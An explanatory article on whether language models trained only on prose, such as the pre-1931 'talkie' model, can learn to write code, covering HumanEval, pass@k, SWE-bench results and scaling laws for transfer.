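# Can a language model trained on prose learn to write code, and what does that say about the spread of AI capabilities?

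## Prose models, code models and what transfer means

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. Most of what people write is prose, but computer programs are text too, and the models that draft letters today also write software. How far does one skill depend on the other? A model trained only on prose might already have much of what it needs to write programs, or it might have to start almost from scratch.

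The answer matters because developers and governments judge what a model can do largely by testing it as it stands. If training on prose makes code easy to learn, a model built for text may lack technical skills when tested but could gain them with modest further training. The same would plausibly be true of unwelcome skills, such as breaking into computer systems. If prose contributes little, developers can keep a model from learning to code by leaving code out of its training data.

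Language models can clearly write code. *Vibe Coding*, a review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), reports that frontier models now solve at least 95% of the short Python exercises that were the standard test in 2021. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 much larger jobs in unfamiliar software, selected for their difficulty. On these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. But current models learn from web data, which includes a great deal of code, so these scores don't show what the prose contributed.

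### How a language model learns

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "She posted the letter on her way to the", a good model gives "station" a fairly high probability and "of" a very low one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, billions of them in a large model) to make that token slightly more probable. The loss is the average prediction error over a text, so a lower loss is better.

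Pre-training is this procedure at a very large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers feeding a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody labels the grammar or facts in these examples. But a model is better at predicting the word after "The capital of Peru is" if its parameters encode some geography, and better at predicting the end of a worked sum if they encode some arithmetic.

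In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They might take a model trained on novels and newspapers and train it further on a few million characters of Python code. The parameters change again, starting from their values at the end of pre-training.

In in-context learning, the user puts examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Given "2 blip 3 is 6, 4 blip 4 is 9, 5 blip 1 is", a capable model can answer 7, although "blip" is an invented word that no training text explains. The model retains nothing from the examples after the conversation ends.

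Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. A developer might ask for a function that sorts a list, run each attempt on some lists, and adjust the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and developers apply it to mathematics and code because a machine can check the answers.

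### What a program shares with prose

Here is a complete function in Python:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    # add up the prices and divide by how many there are
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

Someone who has never programmed can guess what this code does. The name is an English phrase, the second line is a comment that the computer ignores, and "sum" has its usual meaning. The last line follows a common pattern, since many programs divide a total by a count, just as many letters end with the same few words. Prose training data includes these words and the idea of an average, though not necessarily the notation.

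The notation is stricter than prose. If the programmer leaves out the colon at the end of the first line, Python reports an error and runs nothing, whereas a reader of a letter would hardly notice a missing comma. Anyone can also check the function's result. Given the prices 2, 4 and 6, it must return 4. Given an empty list, it crashes because it divides by zero, and nothing in the fluent comment indicates this fault.

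*NatGen* (2022), which presents a model for code, describes these two sides as channels. The natural channel is the names and comments, and the formal channel is the exact meaning that an interpreter or compiler acts on. If a programmer renamed "prices" to "x7" throughout and deleted the comment, the computer would return the same results, but a human reader would lose most of the clues. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) makes the same division by reader. A program has a human reader, who recovers what it means, and a machine reader, which carries it out. Prose has only a human reader, so one would expect it to help mostly with the natural channel. It is much less obvious whether it also helps with the formal one.

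Code is statistically more regular than English. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, credit Hindle and colleagues with discovering in 2012 that statistical models designed for natural language work better on code than on natural language. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, and finds a gap of roughly 2 to 5 bits across five programming languages and three natural ones. Each bit doubles the predictability, so 3 bits is a factor of eight.

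Stricter grammar seems to explain only part of why code is more repetitive than English. Casalnuovo and colleagues removed keywords and operators from the programming language Java, and the corresponding small words from English. In a separate comparison, they supplied the full grammatical structure of both. Java remained more repetitive each time. They also found that legal and technical English, and English written by foreign learners, were about as repetitive as code. They tentatively suggest that people fall back on familiar forms when writing is hard or misunderstanding would have serious consequences. If so, some of the regularity of code comes from a human habit that also shapes prose, which is a modest reason to expect some learning to carry over from prose to code. The reason is only modest because the models in these comparisons had learned from code before predicting it, and a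 model that hasn't may be unable to recognize the same regularity.

### Three questions and a definition

The question in the title contains three questions that need different experiments:

1. Can a model that has read no code write any from examples in the prompt?
2. Can such a model learn to write code with further training?
3. How much does its prose save, compared with starting from nothing?

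*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives a small positive answer to question 1. It reports that a model trained on text from before 1931 wrote simple one-line Python programs after seeing examples. A yes to question 2 proves rather little, because a network that starts with random parameters can also learn to program if it gets enough code. A prose model's success may therefore owe nothing to its prose. Only the comparison in question 3 isolates the contribution of the prose.

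Researchers call that contribution transfer: the change in performance on one kind of task that results from training on another. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring it in units of data. If a model trained on prose needs 1 million characters of Python to reach a certain loss, and an untrained model of the same size needs 11 million, the effective data transferred is 10 million characters, the amount of Python that the prose replaced. Outsiders can interpret a reduction in the data needed more easily than a change in loss.

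Transfer is positive when the earlier training helps and negative when it hurts. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes negative transfer as a long-standing problem in machine learning, and *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) associates it with source material that is only weakly related to the target. Hernandez and colleagues found that, for transfer from English to Python, the amount of Python also matters. Pre-training on English helped when Python was scarce, but when it was plentiful, their smallest models, with about 1 million parameters, did better without the pre-training. They called this effect "ossification", the idea being that pre-training can leave the parameters in a state that is hard to change with further training. They did not test whether better-tuned training would remove the effect, and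 they noted that large models might behave differently. A claim about transfer should therefore specify how much code the model was trained on afterwards.

Transfer also has a direction. Training on prose may help a model with code more or less than training on code helps it with prose, so an experiment in one direction is poor evidence about the other.

### Scoring programs: HumanEval and pass@k

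Loss measures how well a model predicts existing code, which does not establish whether the model can write a working program. Comparing the model's program with a reference solution is little better, since many different programs do the same job and a single wrong character can break a nearly identical one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* using BLEU, a text-overlap score devised for machine translation, and found that correct and incorrect programs often received similar scores.

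HumanEval tests language models on 164 short Python problems by running the code they write. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. An attempt counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, of which there are 7.7 on average. The test's creators wrote the problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing exercises. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, solved none of the problems. Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on Python, solved 28.8% with one attempt at each.

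One attempt is a harsh way to look for a weak ability. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. The final score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues used n = 200.

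Take a problem on which a model gets 2 attempts right out of 200. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 198/200, or 1%. For k = 100, a selection fails only if both correct attempts lie among the 100 left out. The chance of that is (100/200) × (99/199), about 25%, so pass@100 is about 75%. Even a single correct attempt in 200 would give 50%. (It is tempting to treat the 1% as exact and calculate 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, which gives 63%. But the 1% is itself an estimate, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.)

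This sensitivity makes pass@100 good at detecting slight ability. For example, a model that gets 2 attempts in 200 right on every HumanEval problem has a pass@1 score of 1% and a pass@100 score of 75%. A model that always solves the same two problems and never any other scores 1.2% on both. The first model's occasional successes on every problem matter for what further training could do, since reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward.

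A model with a high pass@100 is not necessarily useful, because someone must still pick a correct program out of the hundred, which requires tests or the skill to read the code. HumanEval is far too easy to separate today's leading models, but it remains about the right difficulty for models trained on little or no code.

### What can pass for transfer

A model might write code because its training data included code. This prior exposure is easy to miss when the model's makers describe it as a language model. Chen and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could produce simple programs although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so, but the scraps of code in web text could explain this without transfer. The amount of code needed is not large. GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters, solved about 11% of HumanEval after training on a text collection that was 8% code from GitHub, a site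 where programmers share their work. GPT models trained without that much code scored near zero. Hernandez and colleagues devoted an appendix to the small amounts of Python that might have slipped into their prose data.

In a more extreme form of exposure, the training data contain the test itself. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair reported faults in real Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company abandoned the test because it was increasingly contaminated. Michels and colleagues report that every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce, word for word, either the reference repair or details of the problem text. Such models may be excellent programmers, but their scores on this test are weak evidence of it.

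If a model gained a skill through exposure, a developer could in principle prevent it by removing the relevant material from the training data, but there would be no obvious material to remove if the skill transferred from ordinary prose.

Differences in model size can also look like transfer. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so across a range of sizes, the models that handle prose well will also handle code well, even if neither skill contributes to the other. Chen and colleagues found that loss on Python, after fine-tuning on code, is proportional to N^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger has a loss about a quarter lower. A chart on which prose and code scores rise together therefore provides almost no evidence about transfer. A better test keeps size fixed and changes only the pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues compared each pre-trained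 model with an untrained one of the same size. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" for their historical model, with the same design and the same amount of computation but text from today's web.

### Two senses of "spread"

The spread of AI capabilities can mean transfer, in which training a model in one skill improves another of its skills. It can also mean that an ability one developer has achieved becomes available to other developers and users, which doesn't require transfer between skills. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Abilities can also spread through open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run them and train them further, and their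 makers cannot recall them.

Question 3 involves both senses. Once a model's parameters are public, the main obstacle to adding a skill it lacks is the difficulty of teaching it, which depends partly on transfer. A developer might release a model in good faith after accurate tests in which it failed every measure of some technical skill. If training on general text has already replaced most of the examples needed to learn that skill, a stranger could supply the remaining ones with a small dataset.

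## Models trained on text from before computers

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI began letting outside users try GPT-3, which it had presented as a general model for text, and some soon used it to write code. In one widely shared demonstration, the developer Sharif Shameem described a web-page layout in ordinary English, and GPT-3 returned code that displayed it. An observer could reasonably have supposed that GPT-3 had learned to write code from prose alone.

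But GPT-3's training data included code. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, many of which are tutorials and forum threads that contain code. A web design tutorial, for example, describes a layout next to the code that produces it, which is very close to the task in Shameem's demonstration. OpenAI published the proportions of GPT-3's training sources but not how much code they contained. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so even if only one in a thousand was code, that would be about 300 million tokens of code. The demonstrations are therefore poor evidence that a model can learn to program from prose alone.

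Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer studied a parallel case in their 2022 paper *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*. Models trained on supposedly English text were surprisingly good at tasks in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that the language filters had missed some foreign text in the training collections. Even a share below 1% came to hundreds of millions of tokens, and the models did better in the languages they had more training text in. Much of what looked like transfer from English was probably learned directly from foreign text included by accident.

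Selecting text by publication date is simpler than trying to remove the code from modern text, which requires a filter that catches nearly all of it.

### A library that ends in 1930

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. Talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that date because works published through 1930 are in the public domain in the United States. The date is also more than a decade before the first programmable electronic computers and sixty years before the first release of Python.

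Text from before computers contains some material that resembles programming, such as algebra textbooks, recipes, cipher manuals, and the step-by-step procedure that Ada Lovelace published in 1843 for a calculating machine Charles Babbage never built. A model could learn from this material that the steps of a procedure have an order and that a letter can stand for a number, but it could not learn Python's notation.

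The modern twin was built and trained the same way, except that it was trained on FineWeb, a collection of present-day web text that includes some code. The team has published both models' parameters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the account talkie-lm, and provides the twin's specifically for controlled comparisons.

There are other, smaller vintage models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dating from 1700 to 1913. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians built with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and three models limited to nineteenth-century text, the largest with 3.29 billion parameters. The paper reports tests of five vintage models, including talkie, on common sense, school science and historical knowledge.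 Talkie did best in all three, but none of the tests involves programming, so the evidence on code comes from talkie alone.

Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models and their web-trained counterparts, of increasing size, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Because the vintage models' training text predates Python, each prompt began with a few complete Python functions, chosen at random, followed by the opening of the problem to solve. The model had to infer from these examples that "return" comes before the answer, that the names in brackets stand for the inputs, and that indentation matters. The score was pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if even one of 100 attempts is correct.

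The vintage models solved some problems, but far fewer than their web-trained counterparts. The vintage models' scores rose slowly and steadily as training computation increased roughly a thousandfold. The web-trained models also did poorly. The vertical axis of the published chart ends at 25%, which suggests that even the best of them failed all 100 attempts at about three-quarters of the problems.

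Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program already in the prompt. To write a program that adds two inputs, the model must connect a request in English with the right symbol and names, which is a real but very small piece of programming. Such a program needs no loop, stored intermediate result or decision between cases, which make up most of what a beginner has to learn. The result shows that a model can produce working code in a notation absent from its training, but not that it can compose a program.

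### One changed character

The most striking success that Levine and colleagues report is a cipher problem. The cipher moves each letter five places along the alphabet and wraps round from z to a, so "cat" becomes "hfy". The HumanEval problem supplies a working function that encodes a message in this way and asks for the function that decodes it. Below is the central expression of the encoder, followed by talkie's version for the decoder:

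```python
((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
```

Here "ord" gives the computer's number for a character. Subtracting the number for "a" makes a equal to 0, b equal to 1 and so on. The encoder adds 5, and "% 26" takes the remainder after division by 26, so that shifts past z continue from the start of the alphabet. The last term turns the result back into the computer's number for a letter. Talkie copied all of this but changed the first plus sign to a minus.

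Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions", that is, of how one operation undoes another. There is some reason to think so. Books from before 1931 repeatedly explain that subtraction undoes addition, and a model that had only learned to repeat the prompt would have copied the plus sign along with everything else.

Chance could also produce this answer. A program with no understanding could copy the encoder and replace one of its four arithmetic operators with another, picked at random from Python's signs for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking remainders. Exactly one of the 16 possible replacements gives a correct decoder, so the program would have a 99.8% chance (1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰) of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. If it made a replacement in only one attempt in ten, on average, and otherwise copied the encoder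 unchanged, it would still have a 47% chance. Levine and colleagues do not report how many of talkie's 100 attempts contained the right edit, or how many changed the wrong sign. Without those counts, a single success is very weak evidence of understanding.

Part of the success was certainly luck. To decode "c", which has the number 2, the program computes 2 − 5 = −3 and takes the remainder after division by 26. In Python the remainder is 23, which correctly gives "x". In C it would be −3, and the same expression would yield the character "^". Talkie could have learned which convention Python follows only from the other examples in its prompt, if one of them happened to reveal it.

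The model may also have paired opposites, which falls between understanding the cipher and getting it right by accident. Prose is full of opposites, and a model has to learn them to predict text well. Given "encode" with a plus sign, it might put a minus sign after "decode" much as it would put "down" after "up and", without tracking what happens to any letter. That would be useful transfer from prose, but it would fail on slightly harder ciphers. Suppose the encoder doubled each number and then added 5. The decoder must subtract 5 and then halve, so a model that only replaced each operation with its opposite, without reversing the order, would get it wrong. Pairing opposites seems the most likely explanation on present evidence, and a batch of such ciphers would be an easy way to check.

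In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) is sceptical of the whole test. He argues that a smart person brought forward from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and that talkie has shown that it can't, "not really". The Claude of his title is Claude Shannon, the engineer who showed in the late 1930s that electric circuits can carry out George Boole's logic. Sloan asked talkie whether circuits and Boole's logic might correspond in any way, and it replied that they did not. He concedes that this was not a fair test, since talkie has no training in working through a problem at length, and he still calls the project a triumph.

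Sloan is right about the programs talkie has written from examples. His comparison with a person is less convincing. A visitor from the 1930s would take a course and practise for months, which is closer to fine-tuning, whereas talkie was given a handful of functions and its parameters didn't change.

### Teaching the 1930 model to repair software

For *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned the base version of talkie on 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair. In each session, a language model receives a bug report for a Python project, types commands to search and read the files, edits them, and runs the program to check whether the bug is gone. Talkie was trained to predict what that model wrote, but not the computer's replies.

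The tasks come from a method for producing practice material in bulk, described in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). The software adds bugs to a working project in various ways, keeps those that make an existing test fail, and has a language model write a realistic bug report. Yang, Lieret and colleagues made about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360. They left out the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that learns from these tasks is not trained on the projects in that benchmark.

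ricdomolm tested the result on 446 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each, and repeated the evaluation five times. The model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks, an average of 4.48%. The same recipe applied to the web-trained twin, as ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder* reports, solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three evaluations, or 5.75%.

A model first trained on text that ends in 1930 can thus learn to find and repair some faults in real modern software, though 20 successes in 446 is a low score by any practical standard. These repairs are much harder than the one-line programs that talkie wrote from examples, because the model has to locate the relevant lines in a large project and make a change that passes the project's tests.

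The gap between the twins also looks much smaller than it did on HumanEval, with the 1930 model reaching 78% of the web model's score. The true gap may be smaller still, since the web model leads by fewer than six tasks and two of its three evaluations only equalled the best of the 1930 model's five. The margins in the model cards, ±0.69 and ±1.04 percentage points, are standard deviations between repeated evaluations of the same trained model. They don't measure how much the scores would vary if ricdomolm fine-tuned each model again with the examples in a different order, and that variation could easily be larger. These results therefore don't show whether the web model is better at this task or the two are equal.

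If the gap has really narrowed, the simplest explanation is that the sessions supplied a great deal of the code that the old text lacked. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, made 400,000 sessions from the same family of tasks, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. At that average length, talkie's 100,000 sessions would hold about 1.4 billion tokens, which is far less than the 260 billion tokens of its pre-training but far more than fits in a prompt. After that much training, the modest amount of code in the twin's web text may have stopped mattering.

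Comparing the twins doesn't show how much the old prose contributed. That would require training an untrained model of the same size on the same 100,000 sessions, and ricdomolm reports no such run. It seems unlikely that 1.4 billion tokens could teach a 13-billion-parameter model English and Python from scratch, well enough to repair faults described in English. The old prose therefore probably contributed a lot, but this is a guess that such a run could test.

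Models that had read far more code before the same kind of practice do much better, as the following scores on SWE-bench Verified show.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | Practice sessions | Solved, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-coder | 13 billion | English from before 1931 | 100,000 | 4.48% |
| talkie-web-coder | 13 billion | Modern web text | 100,000 | 5.75% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 7 billion | Qwen 2.5 Coder, a code-heavy model | about 2,000 | 15.2% |
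| mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7 billion | Qwen 3, a modern general model | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| mini-coder-4b | 4 billion | Qwen 3 | 400,000 | 26.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 32 billion | Qwen 2.5 Coder | 5,016 | 40.2% |

Yang and colleagues trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on about a twentieth as many sessions as talkie, and it scored nine times as high (40.2% against 4.48%). It started from a model that had read large quantities of code, and the practice raised its score by 33.4 percentage points, so its starting score was about 7%. The comparison can't separate the effect of having read code from the effects of the other differences. SWE-agent-LM-32B also has two and a half times as many parameters, learned from sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used a different agent program (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer), and was tested on all 500 tasks.

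The two talkie models probably scored lower than the rest in the table because they had less modern pre-training, in which code is one large ingredient. A shortage of parameters does not explain talkie's result, since Olmedo used the same agent program as ricdomolm and his model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored four times as high. Having read no code cannot be the only cause either, because the web twin had read some and did hardly better. Olmedo also had four times as many practice sessions, which may account for part of the difference. Without any practice sessions, the model that he turned into mini-coder-4b solved 4.0% of the tasks, so fine-tuning on 100,000 sessions brought the 1930 model to about the level at which a small modern model starts.

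### Leaks, bad scans and a low floor

Levine and colleagues' account of talkie shows that some later text got into its training collection, although they call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". They filtered the collection with software that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of the model could still name the president in 1936 and the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

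Luo and colleagues measured this leakage by asking the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930 and having another model mark the answers. Under strict marking, which required a correct account and the correct year, talkie got none right. Under looser marking, which ignored the year, it got 0.9% right, or about nine events. On 719 events from before the cutoff, it scored 34.5% under strict marking and 53.3% under looser marking, so the test could detect knowledge that was present in the model. The base version, which ricdomolm fine-tuned, showed less leakage, but its low score is less reassuring because it also got only 2.9% of the earlier events right under strict marking.

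A leaked programming manual would matter here in a way that a leak about a president does not. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model to library records that date a periodical by the year it began. The 1964 volume of a journal founded in 1900 can therefore be included by mistake, and an article on computing could enter in the same way. Levine and colleagues used the same kind of collections and report no separate search for program code. A direct leak of Python is improbable because it would require a document from 1991 or later. Some exposure to older programming languages is harder to rule out, though it would probably be far smaller than GPT-3's exposure to code.

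Most of the other defects put talkie at a disadvantage. All of its training text came from scanning software, which misreads letters and adds stray punctuation. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Such errors could make code especially hard to learn, because a model trained on scanned novels with thousands of misplaced brackets may learn to treat brackets as meaningless.

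Talkie is also weaker than its size suggests. Luo and colleagues found that it scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of the parameters, scored 48.8%. Some of talkie's weakness comes from the wording of the test. When they rewrote suitable questions in the style of the years around 1800, GPT-2 XL fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while talkie stayed at about 52%. HumanEval's problems are written in modern technical English, so a vintage model might fail some of them because the wording is unfamiliar.

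The two libraries also differ in subject matter. Levine and colleagues report that the twins perform similarly on basic language and number tasks, but that the web model scores higher on knowledge questions, and that removing questions no one in 1930 could have answered only halves this gap. The difference between the twins on HumanEval is therefore the combined effect of code, scanning errors, vocabulary and a century of knowledge, and it overstates the effect of code alone, perhaps by a lot.

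Both models score so close to zero on software repair that a real difference between them might not show. Talkie also learned from sessions in which a much stronger model, one that had certainly read code, worked out the solutions. Its score is therefore evidence about how well it can absorb another model's skill, not how well it could develop that skill by trial and error.

SWE-bench Verified also has known faults. OpenAI abandoned it because of contamination, which could only help the web twin, since talkie's library predates every project in the test. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a repair is acceptable. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 produced. METR cautions that the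 agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. If the same proportion held for talkie, which nobody has checked, maintainers would accept about ten of its twenty repairs.

A stronger vintage model would raise the scores, which are now near the floor. Levine and colleagues planned one at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In mid-September their announcement still described the larger model as a plan, and by early October neither a release nor a paper on the coding fine-tune had come to light. The finding that a model trained on text from before 1931 can learn to repair modern software therefore rests, for now, on two model cards and one training run for each twin.

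## How much training on prose saves when a model is taught code

Measuring what talkie's old prose contributed would require giving the same repair sessions to an untrained model of the same size. Hernandez and colleagues made that kind of comparison at OpenAI in February 2021, with much smaller models and ordinary Python files. They repeated it across many model sizes and amounts of code, and fitted a formula to the results. Their study is still the most direct measurement of how much training on prose reduces the amount of code a model needs.

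### Three training routes

The researchers trained one group of models only on Python, starting from random parameters. A second group trained first on prose (24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books) and then on Python. A third group trained first on half prose and half code in other languages (mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++), and then on Python. The Python data consisted of 22 billion characters from public GitHub projects, and the researchers held back 3% of it to measure the loss.

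Model and dataset sizes each spanned a factor of about 10,000. The smallest models had about 1 million parameters. The largest probably had one or two billion, since Hernandez and colleagues describe GPT-3, with 175 billion, as two orders of magnitude beyond their range. Every model trained until its loss on unseen Python stopped falling, so the experiment measures the lowest loss a model can reach with a given amount of code, not how quickly it gets there.

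In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on prose and then on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained only on Python needed roughly 1,000 times as much Python to reach the same loss. The prose therefore replaced about 300 million characters of Python, a quantity called the effective data transferred.

### The formula and a worked example

For models that went from prose to Python, Hernandez and colleagues found that the effective data transferred, D_T, follows a simple law:

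D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38, with k = 1.9 × 10⁴

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. The constant k sets the scale. Both exponents are well below 1, so ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only 1.5, and ten times as many parameters multiply it by 2.4.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 million characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 2,630 and D_F^0.18 is about 18.2, so D_T is 19,000 × 2,630 × 18.2, or roughly 909 million characters. Adding the 10 million characters the model trained on gives 919 million, so an untrained model would need about 92 times as much Python to do as well. With 100 million characters of Python, D_T rises to 1.38 billion and the total to 1.48 billion, which is only about 15 times the amount used.

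The table gives the same multiple for other cases.

| Parameters | 1 million characters of Python | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 105 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 100 million | 251 | 39 | 6.7 |
| 1 billion | 602 | 92 | 15 |

These figures are rough. For the model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters, the formula gives a multiple of about 475, half of what the researchers read off their chart. The formula also applies only when code is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the Python a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss, so the smallest multiples in the table are the least reliable.

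The saving shrinks from left to right because the amount of real code grows tenfold at each step while D_T grows by only half. D_T may grow this slowly because prose teaches a limited number of things that are useful in code, such as the English words in names and comments, or how to keep track of something mentioned a page earlier. A model trained on little Python has to learn these from prose, but a model trained on a lot of Python can learn most of them from the code itself. D_T still rises a little with more Python, perhaps because some lessons from prose become usable only after the model has learned some of the notation. The experiments did not test either explanation.

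The saving grows with model size, evidently because larger models learn more from the same prose. When Hernandez and colleagues trained models only on a small, fixed set of Python code, larger models soon did no better than smaller ones because they had run out of code to learn from. Models that had trained on prose first kept improving with size.

The exponent for model size is about twice the exponent for data, so making the model 10 times larger is worth about as much as collecting 100 times more code. For example, a model with 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python performs as if it had 251 million characters. Using 100 times more Python raises this to 674 million, and using 10 times more parameters raises it to 602 million. A developer who has few examples of a skill and no way to get more can partly make up for the shortage by starting from a larger model.

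### What the exponents might mean

For the models first trained on a mixture of prose and other programming languages, k is 2.1 × 10⁵ and the exponents are 0.096 for data and 0.38 for model size. A model with 1 billion parameters and 10 million characters of Python would then perform as if it had about 261 times as much Python, compared with 92 times if it had first been trained on prose alone.

The exponent for model size was the same on both routes. Hernandez and colleagues infer that it depends on the network's design and the target, here Python, not on the earlier training. They interpret the exponent for data as a measure of distance between the earlier training text and the target, with a smaller exponent meaning they are closer. If the earlier training already covers most of the target, they reason, its contribution hardly depends on how much of the target the model sees later. This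 distance, like transfer, can differ depending on which kind of text the model is trained on first.

Two routes to one programming language are weak evidence for such a general reading. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same kind of law to models of heart signals. Pre-training saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative every time, so the relative savings were larger for smaller models. The form of the law may carry over to other fields, but its numbers clearly don't, and the effect of model size can even reverse.

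### Before any Python at all

Hernandez and colleagues also used the law to estimate what a prose model knows about Python before any fine-tuning. The formula gives zero for no Python, so they used an input of one character. For a model of GPT-3's size, the estimate was 370 million characters of effective data. Raising the input to 300 characters, about the length of a few examples in a prompt, multiplied the effective data by 2.8. That might help explain why GPT-3 did much better on language tests when its prompt included examples.

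The researchers call this analysis "relatively speculative". It extrapolates the law by a factor of about 100 in model size and 100,000 in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them. The same calculation for the mixture of prose and other programming languages gives 4.1 billion characters, about 11 times as many, which is a smaller difference than the researchers had expected.

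Some Python had probably slipped into the prose, so Hernandez and colleagues checked in an appendix whether it explained the result. Without fine-tuning, the larger prose models predicted Python about as well as models trained only on some 72 million characters of Python, an amount equal to 0.3% of the prose collection. Deliberately mixing in another 0.3% of Python raised this equivalent amount by a factor of 4.5, whereas it should only have doubled if the collection had already contained that much Python. The researchers concluded that most of the measured effect was transfer from prose.

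This rules out the possibility that the models learned all their Python from stray code and gained nothing from the prose. But stray code could still have contributed. The added Python had the effect of 3.5 times as much Python, presumably because the prose made it more useful. If stray Python made up 0.09% of the collection and its effect were multiplied in the same way, it would account for the original 0.3%. Most of the effect would still come from the prose, but a model trained on no Python at all might do much worse than the extrapolation suggests.

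### Ossification

The formula always gives a positive D_T, so it can't describe ossification, the harm that pre-training on prose did to the smallest models when Python was plentiful. This harm appeared above about 100 million characters of Python. It persisted even when the models were trained on 10 or 100 times the Python that should have brought them close to their best performance.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that ossification might grow predictably with scale, but their training settings may be partly to blame for it. They used settings chosen for models that start from scratch on natural language, and they tried other learning rates only for a few larger models on small datasets. (The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters.)

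Some later evidence suggests that such settings matter. Developers usually lower the learning rate for fine-tuning, but in *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) got their best results by keeping the original, higher rate when they trained Meta's general model Llama 2 on code. They trained models with at least 7 billion parameters on a vast amount of code and saw no sign that the earlier training had done harm. Ossification may well be real, but so far it has been established as an effect of prose on code only in very small models with one set of training choices.

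### Codex

OpenAI soon had a much larger test of the law. In May 2020 it had collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, which came to 159 gigabytes after filtering. Chen and colleagues used these files to fine-tune GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters, and published the result, Codex, in July 2021.

The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, while GPT-3 solved none. Even a version with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-J, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The skill evidently came from training on code.

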